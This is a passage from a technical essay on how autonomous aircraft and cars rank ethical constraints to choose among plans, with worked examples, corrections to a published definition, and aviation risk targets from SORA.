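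This is a good reason to check plans in advance, but it doesn't show that a failed check must end in refusal. Dennis and colleagues also check plans in advance, but they do it as part of plan selection, so the agent can compare plans instead of accepting or rejecting each one alone.

Suppose a governor blocked all three routes in the brake-failure case. The aircraft has no brakes, so it would keep rolling towards the manned aircraft, following one of the routes the governor had rejected.

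The Asimovian principle of Lindner and colleagues also forbids all three routes. It permits no plan in either of the two trolley problems they tried, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody takes an action that saves them but kills one other person.

Lindner and colleagues also proved that checking a plan against such principles can take a lot of computing. Do-no-harm may require a separate check for every combination of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations. The problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. An agent with a ranking only has to count entries in short lists, but this comparison leaves out the harder task of predicting what each plan would violate, which the planner has already done.

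Designers could also keep the vetoes and write exceptions to them, such as letting a car use a bicycle lane to avoid a crash. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, but describes listing every combination of conflicting requirements in advance as cumbersome and often intractable.

A ranking always produces an answer if there is at least one plan. Dennis and Fisher require the aircraft to select a plan in any situation. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, take the same view of self-driving cars. In their method, no problem counts as infeasible, because a vehicle must sometimes "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

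With a ranking alone, the agent will accept the best available plan even if every plan is very poor. If a planner with little time returns only the field with people in it, the agent will land there. A designer can reduce this risk by setting a threshold rank. If the best plan breaks a constraint at or above that rank, the agent asks the planner for more plans, and uses the best one it has when time runs out.

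Vetoes still suit constraints that the aircraft can always obey, such as never sending a false distress call. To test a proposed veto, the writer should look for a situation in which every option, including doing nothing, breaks it. If there is one, the constraint should be soft.

### Duties that begin after a breach

Ranked constraints resemble what philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise when someone violates another duty. For example, in the rule "Do not hit anything, but if you do, report it," the duty to report arises only after a collision.

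Dennis and colleagues explain that a lower-ranked contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force only after a breach of a higher-ranked one, whereas all their soft constraints are in force at the same time. If the list in the fuel-low case were written as "do not hit people; if you hit people, at least do not damage infrastructure", and so on, an aircraft that avoided the people would have no duty concerning the infrastructure. It would have no reason to prefer the road to the power lines, or an empty field to either of them.

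Some duties begin with a breach, and the list can include them by treating the breach as a context. For example, "fails to report the collision" would be a constraint in the context "has hit something", and "keeps the propellers turning" could be one in the context "about to hit a person".

### How the agent compares two plans

Dennis and colleagues favour the plan that breaks the fewest constraints "both in number and in gravity". Their definition makes this precise. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the sets of constraints that plans *p*₁ and *p*₂ break. The printed version makes *p*₁ more ethical than *p*₂ if either of these clauses is true:

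1. There is a constraint E(*c*, *φ*, *i*) in *S*₂ such that *i* > *j* for every constraint E(*c*, *φ*′, *j*) in *S*₂.
2. *S*₁ contains fewer constraints of some rank *i* than *S*₂ does, and for each constraint in *S*₁ with a rank *k* > *i*, there is exactly one constraint in *S*₂ of rank *k*.

If neither plan is better than the other, they are equally ethical.

Clause 1 contains a misprint. It names *S*₂ twice, and no set contains an item that ranks above every item in the set, itself included. As printed, the clause can never be true. The second *S*₂ should be *S*₁:

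1. There is a constraint E(*c*, *φ*, *i*) in *S*₂ such that *i* > *j* for every constraint E(*c*, *φ*′, *j*) in **S₁**.

In words, *p*₁ is better if *p*₂ breaks something worse than anything *p*₁ breaks.

Clause 2 also goes wrong if a programmer takes "exactly one" literally and some constraints share a rank. Suppose that plan A breaks one constraint of rank 2 and one of rank 1, while plan B breaks two of rank 2. The clause makes A better than B because A has fewer rank-2 breaches. But it also makes B better than A, because B has no rank-1 breach and A has exactly one rank-2 breach to match each of B's. The clause must have been intended to require that the two plans break equal numbers of constraints at every rank above *i*.

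A version that avoids both problems counts the breaches. Let *n*₁(*i*) and *n*₂(*i*) be the number of constraints of rank *i* that each plan breaks. Then *p*₁ is better than *p*₂ if there is a rank *i* for which

*n*₁(*i*) < *n*₂(*i*), and *n*₁(*k*) = *n*₂(*k*) for every *k* > *i*.

The agent starts at the highest rank and prefers the plan with fewer breaches there. If the numbers are equal, it moves down one rank and repeats the comparison. Two plans tie only if their numbers are equal at every rank. This is called a lexicographic comparison because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

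Only the order of the ranks matters, so ranks of 1, 2 and 3 give the same choices as 1, 50 and 900. This also means no number of breaches at lower ranks can outweigh one at a higher rank.

In her later talk on the method, Dennis gives a slightly different rule. It sets aside the constraints that both plans break, compares the worst of the rest, and if those are equally bad, prefers the plan with fewer breaches in total. The two rules agree if every constraint has its own rank, but can disagree when constraints share a rank. Suppose each plan breaks a different constraint of rank 3, and the first plan also breaks two of rank 1 while the second also breaks one of rank 2. The first plan is better under the 2013 order because its other breaches are less serious, but the second is better under the rule in the talk because it has fewer breaches, so a developer has to choose one rule and state it.

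### The three scenarios worked through

The tables below show how many constraints of each rank a plan breaks, according to the annotations that Dennis and colleagues supplied.

**Brake failure on the runway**

| Plan | Rank 4: manned aircraft | Rank 3: people | Rank 2: airport hardware | Rank 1: own aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

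At rank 4, going straight on is worse than either turn. At rank 3, turning right is worse than turning left, so the agent turns left. An agent that only counted breaches would go straight on, because that plan breaks one constraint and each turn breaks two.

**Intruder approaching head-on**

| Plan | Rank 4: aircraft | Rank 3: objects on the ground | Rank 2: turn-right rule, 500-foot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
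| Turn left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Return to base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency landing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent first turns left, because that plan breaks no constraint above rank 2. The intruder matches the turn, so the agent needs another plan. Returning to base and landing both risk a collision with an aircraft, but landing also risks hitting something on the ground. The agent therefore returns to base, and this works.

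If the annotation for turning left included the risk of collision, that plan would have one breach at rank 4 and one at rank 2, and returning to base would come first. The agent would also save the time it spent on the failed turn, which the plan order does not account for.

**Low fuel**

| Plan | Rank 5: people | Rank 4: infrastructure | Rank 3: objects on the ground | Rank 2: 500-foot rule | Rank 1: own aircraft |
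|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The field with people is the worst at rank 5. The road and the field with power lines are equal at rank 4, and the road is better at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road. If the road is closed, it chooses the field with power lines, even though landing there breaks four constraints and landing among people breaks two.

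This case also shows why a programmer shouldn't add up the ranks. The totals are 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road. With the road closed, an agent that chose the lowest total would land among the people.

The 2024 version of the case annotates the plans with only the four general constraints, so the road plan and the power-line plan tie because each breaks only "do not damage property". The 2013 list separates them because it has an entry for objects on the ground, which is a practical reason to write concrete constraints in some detail.

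### The reversed ranks in the runway code

This table sets the ranks in the text of Dennis and colleagues beside the reversed ones in their code for the brake failure.

| Constraint | Rank in the text | Rank in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Do not collide with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Do not collide with people | 3 | 2 |
| Do not collide with manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

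With the ranks in the code, turning left violates constraints of ranks 4 and 3, turning right violates constraints of ranks 4 and 2, and going straight on violates only a constraint of rank 1. By the paper's definition, the agent therefore goes straight on, into the manned aircraft. Its second choice is to turn right, towards the member of staff, and its last is to turn left.

Treating 1 as the worst rank would fix the runway case but break the head-on case, whose code follows the text. There, a collision with an aircraft has rank 4, which would become the mildest breach on the list, and the agent would return to base before trying a left turn. The paper reports that it turned left first, and Dennis's talk confirms that the aircraft turns left. Neither ordering of the ranks therefore reproduces both results. The runway listing is abridged, and the program that ran may not have contained the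 error.

The notation is easy to misread. A higher rank means a worse breach, but Dennis and Fisher also write the general order as *f*₄ > *f*₃ > *f*₂ > *f*₁, where *f*₄ is property and *f*₁ is people. In that formula, the greater-than sign means that the constraint on its left is more acceptable to break than the one on its right. A reader who took it for an order of importance would put property above people.

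Writers can avoid reversing the ranks by listing the constraints by name, starting with the one that is worst to violate, and letting software assign the numbers. They can also test the finished agent with two invented plans, one that only bends the aircraft's own wing and one that only hits a manned aircraft. An agent with reversed ranks would choose the plan that hits the manned aircraft.

### Constraints of equal rank

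Two constraints may share a rank. In the head-on case, the turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule both have rank 2, which the 2024 definition of an ethical policy explicitly allows. The definition requires a total order, meaning that every pair of constraints must be compared, but the order need not be strict, so violating one constraint may be ranked as equally bad as violating another.

When two constraints share a rank, the agent counts breaches within that rank, so a plan that breaks both is worse than a plan that breaks one. If they had separate ranks, breaking only the more serious constraint would be worse than breaking only the other. A writer should therefore give two constraints the same rank only if they would accept a breach of either in exchange for a breach of the other.

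The 2013 order gives no way to choose between plans that tie at every rank, so the policy should include a tie-break, such as preferring the plan that the aircraft can still abandon later. A turn would then rank above a landing in a ploughed field, since the aircraft can turn back but usually can't take off again from the field.

### Constraints that nobody has compared

The 2013 agent can be in only one context at a time, so a single list always applies. Dennis and colleagues describe a case without that assumption, in which contexts *c*₁ and *c*₂ overlap. The policy contains E(*c*₁, *φ*₁, 1) and E(*c*₁, *φ*₂, 2) for the first context, and E(*c*₂, *φ*₁, 1) and E(*c*₂, *φ*₃, 2) for the second. Both *φ*₂ and *φ*₃ are worse to break than *φ*₁, but the policy does not rank *φ*₂ and *φ*₃ against each other.

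For instance, *c*₁ could be an emergency landing and *c*₂ a flight over a nature reserve. Damaging the aircraft is *φ*₁, blocking a public road is *φ*₂, and landing in a seal colony is *φ*₃. An aircraft that has to make an emergency landing in the reserve is in both contexts. It can rank a landing that only damages the aircraft above the other two options, but it can't choose between blocking the road and landing in the seal colony.

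The two constraints' ranks can't be meaningfully compared because they come from separate lists. Both constraints have rank 2, which means only that each is second from the bottom of its own list. A simple program that compared the numbers would report a tie, wrongly implying that someone had judged the two harms equally bad, when nobody has judged how they compare.

Adding a harm to one plan can show the difference between two harms that are equally bad and two that haven't been compared. Suppose that landing on the road would also damage the aircraft. If blocking the road and landing among the seals were equally bad, the damage would make landing among the seals the better plan. If nobody has compared them, the damage doesn't determine which plan is better.

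Dennis and colleagues note that the agent would then need a different way to select plans, and leave this to future work. The simplest remedy is to rank all the concrete constraints in one master list and apply the relevant part in each context. "Hits a person" would then have the same rank during taxiing and landing, and overlapping contexts could not have conflicting rankings. Drawing up the list takes more work, since its writers must compare harms that rarely occur together. If that is too much work, software can at least search for contexts that may overlap and report the pairs of constraints that still need a decision.

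### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, allow such gaps deliberately. They define a rulebook as a set of rules with a preorder, which is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs of rules uncompared. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, there is a more important rule that *y* breaks more than *x* does.

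Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, lists three relations between two rules: one has priority, they have equal rank, or they are incomparable. Her example of an incomparable pair is the safety of property and the safety of animals. Dennis and colleagues always put animals first, so the two approaches can differ when an aircraft could land either in a field with a sheep or in a field crossed by power lines. If the two rules were incomparable and nothing else were at stake, both landings would be optimal, because Wongpiromsarn calls a plan optimal if no other plan is strictly better.

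Censi and colleagues show the effect of a gap in the ranking with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. One path ends at the obstacle. Another stays in the lane and passes the obstacle too closely. Two more cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, one by a longer detour. Getting past the obstacle is the most important rule, and keeping the path short is the least important. If lane keeping and safe distance are not ranked against each other, the rulebook rules out the blocked path and the longer detour, but gives no preference between the close pass and the shorter detour. Ranking lane keeping above distance selects the close pass, and the opposite order selects the shorter detour.

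The gap is useful while people are still drafting the rules. A regulator can fix the priorities it cares about and leave manufacturers to refine the rest of the rulebook into a total order. Censi and colleagues want public debate and regulation to settle the rules on safety and liability. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other priority groups as open to discussion. In 2019 their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups.

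They also proved that a developer can add a priority between two rules that had none, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others without losing any strict preference in the old rulebook. Adding a rule higher up can overturn earlier decisions. An aircraft operator could therefore add noise at the bottom of an approved list without affecting any choice the list had already settled, but would need to check the scenarios again after adding a constraint in the middle.

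Equal rank works differently in a rulebook than in the 2013 order. In a rulebook, if one plan breaks the first of two equal rules and another breaks the second, neither plan is better, even if one of them also commits a minor extra breach. To choose between them, the developer first has to merge the two rules, for example by adding their scores. Counting breaches of the same rank, as Dennis and colleagues do, is equivalent to merging rules that each score 0 or 1. Once all the rules are ranked in a single sequence, a rulebook gives the same lexicographic comparison as the corrected 2013 order.

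A preorder also rules out cycles. If different people judged different pairs, their answers might make a road better than a greenhouse, the greenhouse better than a field of sheep, and the field better than the road. Wherever the agent chose to land, another site would be better. Software can search for such cycles before anyone assigns ranks.

In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, changing one priority changed which vehicle a car's planner chose to hit. The team simulated two vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead of a Renault Zoe and moving towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the team limited its braking so that it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the other lane and hit the vehicle there, because this left more distance for braking. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority,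 the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

The second ranking protected the company from blame but left less room to brake. Ranking aircraft collisions by who had right of way could similarly reduce blame while putting the people in the other aircraft at greater risk.

### Planners that use the ranking

The 2013 agent compares only the plans it receives. The planner has no access to the agent's ranking, so it can't prioritize avoiding the worst harms. The planner might return three routes off the runway and miss a fourth that would bend a wing but leave the lights undamaged. Minimum-violation planning avoids this problem by using the ranking in the search for a plan.

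Most of this research concerns road vehicles. Halder and colleagues use the example of a broken-down vehicle blocking a lane. Their planner has to leave the lane to get past. Under its priorities, a path that returns to the lane afterwards ranks above one that makes slightly more progress but doesn't return.

Searching by rank is slow because the usual method solves a separate problem for each constraint. It optimizes for the most important constraint, then for the next without worsening the first, and so on. Halder and colleagues instead combine all the constraints into a single number. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and store it in its own group of binary digits, with the most important constraint first. The planner searches for the plan with the smallest number.

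The same method works with the tables above if each row becomes a number. The smallest number marks the best plan. On the runway, turning left gives 0011, turning right 0101 and going straight 1000. In the fuel-low case, the road gives 01010, the power lines 01111 and the field with people 10010. With decimal digits, this works as long as no plan breaks more than nine constraints of the same rank. Violations that can take any value, such as a distance, must be rounded, because in general no single number can preserve a lexicographic order over them.

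*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation and Repair* (2026) describes a simpler way for drones to handle conflicting requirements. The system translates instructions in ordinary language into signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "reach the roof within two minutes and always stay above 30 metres". If the planner finds no route that meets every requirement, the system uses the planner's feedback to revise them, which may include relaxing some of the task's objectives, and tries again.

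Giving up a deadline before accepting any harm is sensible and has the same effect as ranking the task below every ethical constraint. But an aircraft nearly out of fuel has already abandoned its task, so relaxing the task won't give it a better place to land.

A planner can search for better plans if it has the ranking, but the operator then has to share the ranking with whoever runs the planner. This is a minor concern if the planner is on board. If it is an outside service, the operator can instead ask for many varied plans and let the agent compare them, though the best plan may be missing. Either way, the agent should record why it rejected each alternative. With a lexicographic comparison, the record needs only the highest rank at which the two plans differed and the number of breaches each had at that rank. An investigator could then check the choice without running the program again.

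## Allowing for the chance and the size of the harm

Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a constraint, not to what degree. A plan's annotation is therefore the same whether the chance of hitting somebody is nine in ten or one in ten million.

### Three sheep and one person

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. An aircraft has to land, and its planner finds two sites. Plan A has a 0.9 chance of killing each of three sheep. Plan B has a one in ten million chance of injuring a person and puts nothing else at risk.

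People rank above animals, so an agent with a strict ranking chooses A. It will almost certainly kill at least one sheep, to spare somebody a risk too small to notice. Other ways of comparing the plans give different answers:

| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Risks animals | Risks people | A |
| Ignore risks to people below one in a million | Risks animals | No breach | B |
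| Expected cost, one person = 1 million sheep | 2.7 sheep | 0.1 sheep | B |
| Expected cost, one person = 100 million sheep | 2.7 sheep | 10 sheep | A |

The strict ranking chooses plan A only if A carries no risk to people, and no real field is entirely free of that risk, because somebody might be asleep behind a hedge. If the planner recorded every risk above zero, both plans would risk hitting a person, so the agent would compare the risks to animals to break the tie and would choose B. Even a strict ranking therefore needs a threshold below which the planner ignores a risk. Whoever wrote the annotations for the 2013 prototype had already decided which risks to leave out.

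Comparing exact probabilities rank by rank doesn't solve the problem either. Two plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk to people, and the agent would choose the less risky one even if the difference were one in a billion, so anything ranked below people would hardly ever affect its choice.

### Thresholds

With a threshold, the planner annotates a breach only if its chance reaches a set level. The threshold is easy to add to the 2013 method, since the agent still receives a plain list. In the example, a threshold of one in a million removes the only entry against plan B.

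Setting the threshold is an ethical judgement, because it fixes how much risk the aircraft may impose on somebody without counting it. That judgement also depends on whether the threshold applies to each decision or to the whole fleet. A one in ten million chance of injuring somebody sounds negligible for one landing, but a fleet that took that risk 10,000 times a day would injure somebody about every 1,000 days. A threshold for each decision therefore also needs a limit on the fleet's total risk.

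A planner can also overlook a risk by checking each part of it separately. Suppose a route passes fifty houses, with a one in 20 million chance of injuring somebody at each. The risk at any single house doesn't reach the threshold, but the risk for the whole route is 2.5 in a million, which does. The planner should add up the chances for the whole plan before it applies the threshold.

Above the threshold, a two-in-a-million chance of hitting a person still produces the same annotation as a near-certain collision, so the agent may choose between them based on the runway lights.

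### Weights

Weights put all harms on one scale. The agent multiplies each harm by its chance, adds up the results and takes the plan with the lowest total. If *w* is the number of sheep that count as much as one injured person, the two plans are equal when

*w* × 0.0000001 = 3 × 0.9,

which gives *w* = 27 million. With a lower weight the agent chooses B, and with a higher one it chooses A.

Any agent that chooses A is acting as if a person were worth more than 27 million sheep, even if nobody wrote that number down. Few people could say whether a person is worth 20 million sheep or 30 million, and many would object to the question. If a fleet faced the same choice in ten million landings and always chose B, it would injure about one person and spare about 27 million sheep.

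The answer also depends on an accurate probability. If the real chance of injuring somebody is one in a million, the turning point falls to 2.7 million sheep. Nobody can check a probability that small by flying the landing repeatedly and counting injuries, so the developer has to calculate it from other estimates, such as how often people enter the field and how often the camera misses them.

If harms are added together, enough small ones will also outweigh a grave one. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering*, the preprint on drones that herd birds away from runways, warns that the penalties for a forgivable behaviour may add up over many occurrences until the agent accepts a behaviour that is unacceptable under any circumstances. This can happen unless the designer knows the greatest total that the penalties for the forgivable behaviour can reach. With invented numbers, if the penalty is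 1 for startling a bird and 1,000 for hitting a person, the drone will hit a person to avoid startling 1,001 birds.

The preprint warns that making the grave penalty enormous can make the calculation unstable. In the usual format for decimal numbers, a computer can't distinguish 10¹⁷ from 10¹⁷ + 1, so the penalty for startling a bird would be lost from the total. The preprint instead recommends working out limits that keep the penalties in proportion. In its example, penalties for drones that fail to hold together as a group run from 41 to 70, while penalties for injury run from 121 to 130, so the worst grouping carries a smaller penalty than any injury. That holds for a single move, but two moves at 70 total 140, which is more than the penalty for any injury. If an act is unacceptable, it's safer to keep it out of the sum, either as a hard constraint or at a higher rank.

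The preprint also keeps penalties separate from rewards so that one can't cancel the other. On a delivery aircraft, this would stop the agent from offsetting the penalty for an injury with the reward for arriving on time.

### Ranks for bands of risk

The third remedy keeps the ranking but ranks combinations of harm and likelihood. The planner works out which band a plan's risk falls into and annotates the plan with that band. This invented list would suit the sheep example:

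| Rank | Breach |
|---|---|
| 5 | Chance of injuring a person of 1 in 1,000 or more |
| 4 | Chance of injuring a person from 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Chance of killing an animal of 1 in 10 or more |
| 2 | Chance of injuring a person from 1 in 100 million up to 1 in a million |
| 1 | Chance of killing an animal from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 10 |

Plan A breaches rank 3 and plan B breaches only rank 2, so the agent chooses B. If the risk to the person rose to two in a million, plan B would breach rank 4 and the agent would choose A.

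Webster, Fisher and colleagues note in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that aviation regulators require failures with worse consequences to be less probable. A list of bands applies the same idea to choices during the flight.

The ethical judgements lie in where each band starts and ends and in how the bands for different harms are ranked against each other. A likely animal death has rank 3, so it counts as worse than a risk to a person of 0.9 in a million but less bad than one of 1.1 in a million. The agent treats all risks within a band as equally bad, so a risk of two in a million counts the same as one of 900 in a million, because both have rank 4.

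Regulators' risk tables also have cutoffs. SORA sorts operations into ground risk classes by the size and speed of the aircraft and the number of people below. In the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the table puts a 3-metre drone in class 5 if the population density is at most 500 people per square kilometre, and in class 6 if it is 600 or 5,000.

Small changes can also matter at the edge of a size band. In consultation comments published by EASA, the Drone Industry Association Switzerland complained that increasing a drone's size from 1.00 to 1.01 metres made the calculated danger area jump. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) still use different formulas on either side of one metre. But they let an operator calculate the area for its own aircraft instead of accepting the band's value, which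 can help when a drone is slightly too large for a band. In their example, a 3.4-metre drone with a calculated area of 62 square metres moves down into the 3-metre column.

Treating two risks as equal whenever they are close avoids the fixed edges of bands, but it can leave the agent without a best plan. Suppose the agent ignores differences in human risk below 0.5 in a million and must choose among three plans. The plans carry risks to people of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in a million and would kill three sheep, two sheep and one sheep respectively. The 1.4 plan beats the 1.0 plan because it kills fewer sheep, and the 1.8 plan beats the 1.4 plan for the same reason. But the 1.0 plan beats the 1.8 plan because the difference in human risk is large enough to count. Fixed bands can't produce such a cycle, which is a good reason to accept their edges.

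### The number and severity of injuries

In the brake-failure case, hitting a manned aircraft ranks as worse than hitting a person, presumably because an aircraft may have several people in it. If so, the manned-aircraft category brings the number of people into a ranking that isn't supposed to count them. If it must choose between them, the agent will steer into a group of ten ground staff rather than hit an aircraft with one pilot aboard.

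A writer who wants the penalty to depend on numbers should include them directly, but then has to decide how quickly the penalty should grow as they rise. The bird preprint sets out three views of a crash. On the first, every crash gets the same penalty, however many birds or drones it involves. On the second, the penalty is proportional, so ten crashes get five times the penalty of two. On the third, a crash involving ten gets 100 times the penalty of a crash involving one.

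Applying these views to people can reverse a choice. In another invented example, plan C is certain to injure one person, while plan D has a one in ten chance of injuring ten people and otherwise injures nobody.

| Penalty for injuring *n* people | Expected penalty, plan C | Expected penalty, plan D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.1 | D |
| *n* | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| *n*² | 1 | 10 | C |

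The flat penalty gives no weight to the nine other people in plan D. With the squared penalty, the tenth person adds 19 and a person alone adds only 1, which would be hard to justify to the person alone. The proportional penalty is the best default because it gives everybody the same weight. An operator who particularly wants to avoid a disaster may still have reason to prefer the squared penalty, for example if a local hospital could treat one casualty but not ten.

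The preprint also considers a penalty that grows more slowly as numbers rise, since the step from no injuries to one may matter more than the step from 1,000 to 1,001. It gives designers ten curves to choose from, built from S-shaped and power functions. Some rise early and some late. Others are lowest or highest in the middle, which suits a drone that should be neither too close to the birds nor too far away.

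The flat penalty also doesn't steer the drone towards the least crowded direction when all directions lead to a crash, because every crash carries the same penalty. The preprint suggests adding very small amounts for the number involved, chosen so that they don't interfere with the other penalties.

Severity raises the same questions as numbers. SORA counts only deaths. When an aircraft slides along the ground, EASA's guidelines exclude the area it crosses after its energy falls to 290 joules, which they treat as non-lethal. A 25-kilogram drone has that much energy at about 17 kilometres per hour. It could still seriously injure someone at that speed, but an agent that used the same limit would record no harm. If the planner can tell deaths from injuries, the list should have a separate entry for each.

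### Combining two penalties

The bird preprint uses its penalties to settle what it calls moral tensions, in which one consideration favours an option that another opposes. For example, a drone may have to choose between holding its formation and avoiding an injury. The preprint assigns each kind of conflict to an arbitrator, a part of the program with its own rule for that conflict. It rejects two alternatives, solving one large optimisation problem and negotiation between the competing aims, as too demanding for a drone with little time.

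A fixed weighted average would be the simplest rule, but it assumes that the trade-off between injuries and formation never changes. The preprint proposes two alternatives and reports no tests of either.

The Morton score method turns each penalty into a whole-number score and interleaves the scores' binary digits to form a single code. If the formation score is 2 (010 in binary) and the injury score is 5 (101), alternating their digits, starting with formation, gives 011001, or 25. Pairs of scores that are close together usually get nearby codes, so the designer can draw one penalty curve over the codes instead of a surface over both scores.

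Similar scores do not always get similar codes. With a formation score of 0, raising the injury score from 2 to 3 moves the code from 4 to 5, but raising it from 3 to 4 moves the code from 5 to 16. A much worse outcome can also get a lower code than a milder one. An injury score of 7 with a formation score of 3 has the code 31, while no injury with a formation score of 4 has the code 32. If the penalty rose steadily with the code, the drone would accept the injuries to keep a slightly tidier formation. The preprint acknowledges that a single curve will overstate some penalties and understate others. Keeping each constraint's digits together, as Halder and colleagues do, is much safer when one harm should have priority.

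In the other method, the designer divides the formation penalty by the injury penalty and chooses the ratio at which the two matter equally, called the point of indifference. The ranges in the preprint give ratios from 0.315 to 0.579, and the example sets the point at 0.4. The drone considers only injury below that point, and above it also gives formation some weight, a little at first and more as the ratio rises.

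This method at least makes the ethical judgement visible, as a single number that somebody has to choose. But a ratio can't show how bad a situation is overall. Penalties of 65 for formation and 121 for injury give almost the same ratio as 70 and 130, although the second situation is worse in both respects. The method also works for only two considerations at a time.

The question behind it is useful even if the aircraft never calculates a ratio. A practical way to find a weight or the edge of a band is to show people pairs of plans and change one number until they no longer mind which plan the aircraft takes. In the sheep example, that number would be the chance of injuring the person.

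### The risk that aviation accepts

Regulators have already set a target for the risk that drones may pose to people on the ground. As EASA sets it out, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours, not counting people involved in the operation. It comes from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS). The EU and the UK have both adapted SORA, and its current version, 2.5, is in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024).

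JARUS chose the figure so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than manned aviation, reasoning that society already accepts that level of risk. But people may tolerate a risk because they have never been asked about it. The CAA assumes for now that an application made with the UK method meets the target, while it works with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the underlying assumptions. An editorial note on the CAA's text gives 1 October 2026 as the date for an amendment, so operators should check the latest wording.

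To see what the target requires, multiply three numbers:

expected deaths per flight hour = losses of control per hour × critical area × population density

A 2023 draft from EASA defines the critical area as the ground on which a crash would be expected to kill anybody standing there. EASA's guidelines put this area at 65 square metres for a drone of up to 3 metres. The CAA's guidance uses 500 people per square kilometre for villages. At that density, each loss of control would cause an expected 0.0325 deaths, or about one death in 31 crashes. To stay below one death per million hours, the drone could lose control over a village only about once in 32,500 hours. Over countryside with 5 people per square kilometre, it could lose control about once in 325 hours.

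This calculation assumes that everybody is outdoors and spread evenly over the ground, and it ignores measures such as parachutes. The full method allows for such measures, and for buildings that a drone is not expected to penetrate. It then assigns the operation one of six assurance levels, each with its own safety requirements. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, from the Estonian transport authority's document register, takes the rate of losing control per hour as 10 to the power of minus the level, which at level II means less than once in 100 hours. A commenter in an EASA consultation pointed out that the target for deaths is the same at every level, so level III implies about 1,000 losses of control for each death.

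For collisions in the air, the target is one per 10 million flight hours where aircraft mainly keep themselves apart, and one per billion where air traffic services separate them. These figures are meant to match the existing safety of manned aviation. They are not weights, so they don't imply that a collision is as bad as ten deaths, or a thousand, and they don't cover how an agent should choose between a person and an aircraft. SORA has no figure for sheep because environmental protection is outside its scope.

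An average population density may not show who bears the risk. Suppose a drone spends 59 minutes over countryside with 5 people per square kilometre and one minute over a town with 5,000. The average density is about 88, which gives the right total of expected deaths but reveals little about the risk to people in the town. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that operators used to average in this way, and that the SORA guidance describes averaging as more appropriate for manned aviation, where the passengers are exposed throughout the flight. The UK method uses the highest density in the area at risk, which puts a 3-metre drone on this flight in class 6 instead of class 5.

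### From flight hours to an emergency landing

The target of one in a million would be a poor threshold for annotations because it is a rate per flight hour, and nearly all flight hours pass without a failure. The agent chooses a landing site after something has gone wrong, when the aircraft is almost certain to come down.

If the 3-metre drone crashes out of control, the chance of killing somebody is below one in a million only where there is less than about one person per 65 square kilometres. Almost any field would exceed that threshold. An agent choosing between the edge of a village and a pasture with sheep would therefore find both annotated with "people", but only the pasture annotated with "animals". It would choose the village, where the expected number of deaths is 100 times higher.

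A planner that minimises expected casualties avoids this mistake by estimating the number of deaths at each site and including the chance that the aircraft doesn't get there. Suppose the drone is sure to reach the village, but has a 5 per cent chance of falling short of the pasture and hitting a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre. With the same critical area throughout, heading for the village gives 0.0325 expected deaths and heading for the pasture gives about 0.0166, so the pasture is still better. If the chance of falling short rises above about 10 per cent, the village becomes the better choice.

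The planner can also combine a population map with the camera. If the camera misses one person in ten and shows nobody at the village site, the expected number of deaths there falls to a tenth, or 0.00325. That is still ten times the figure for a pasture that the aircraft is sure to reach but hasn't checked with its camera. A planner that relied on the camera alone would wrongly prefer the village site because it looked clear.

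Minimising casualties is itself an ethical choice, since it gives every death the same weight and ignores who has already borne the most risk. It also leaves out animals and property. An agent can still use the estimates in a ranking if the ranking includes bands for expected deaths per landing, with edges at, for example, 0.001 and 0.01. If the agent were certain to reach the pasture, the village would fall in the worst band and the pasture in the mildest, so the agent would choose the pasture even if landing there put the sheep at risk.

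## Justifying the list and the ranking

An operator whose aircraft comes down in the pasture has put the sheep at risk to protect people in the village, and the farmer may ask why. The operator could appeal to an ethical theory, the law or public opinion, each of which gives some support for ranking people above things. The case for ranking animals second is weaker, and none of them settles how an aircraft should choose between two people.

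### What ethical theories support

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the ranking in the Liverpool prototype as a version of W. D. Ross's ethical theory. Three of the prototype's designers co-wrote the paper, so this is close to their own account.

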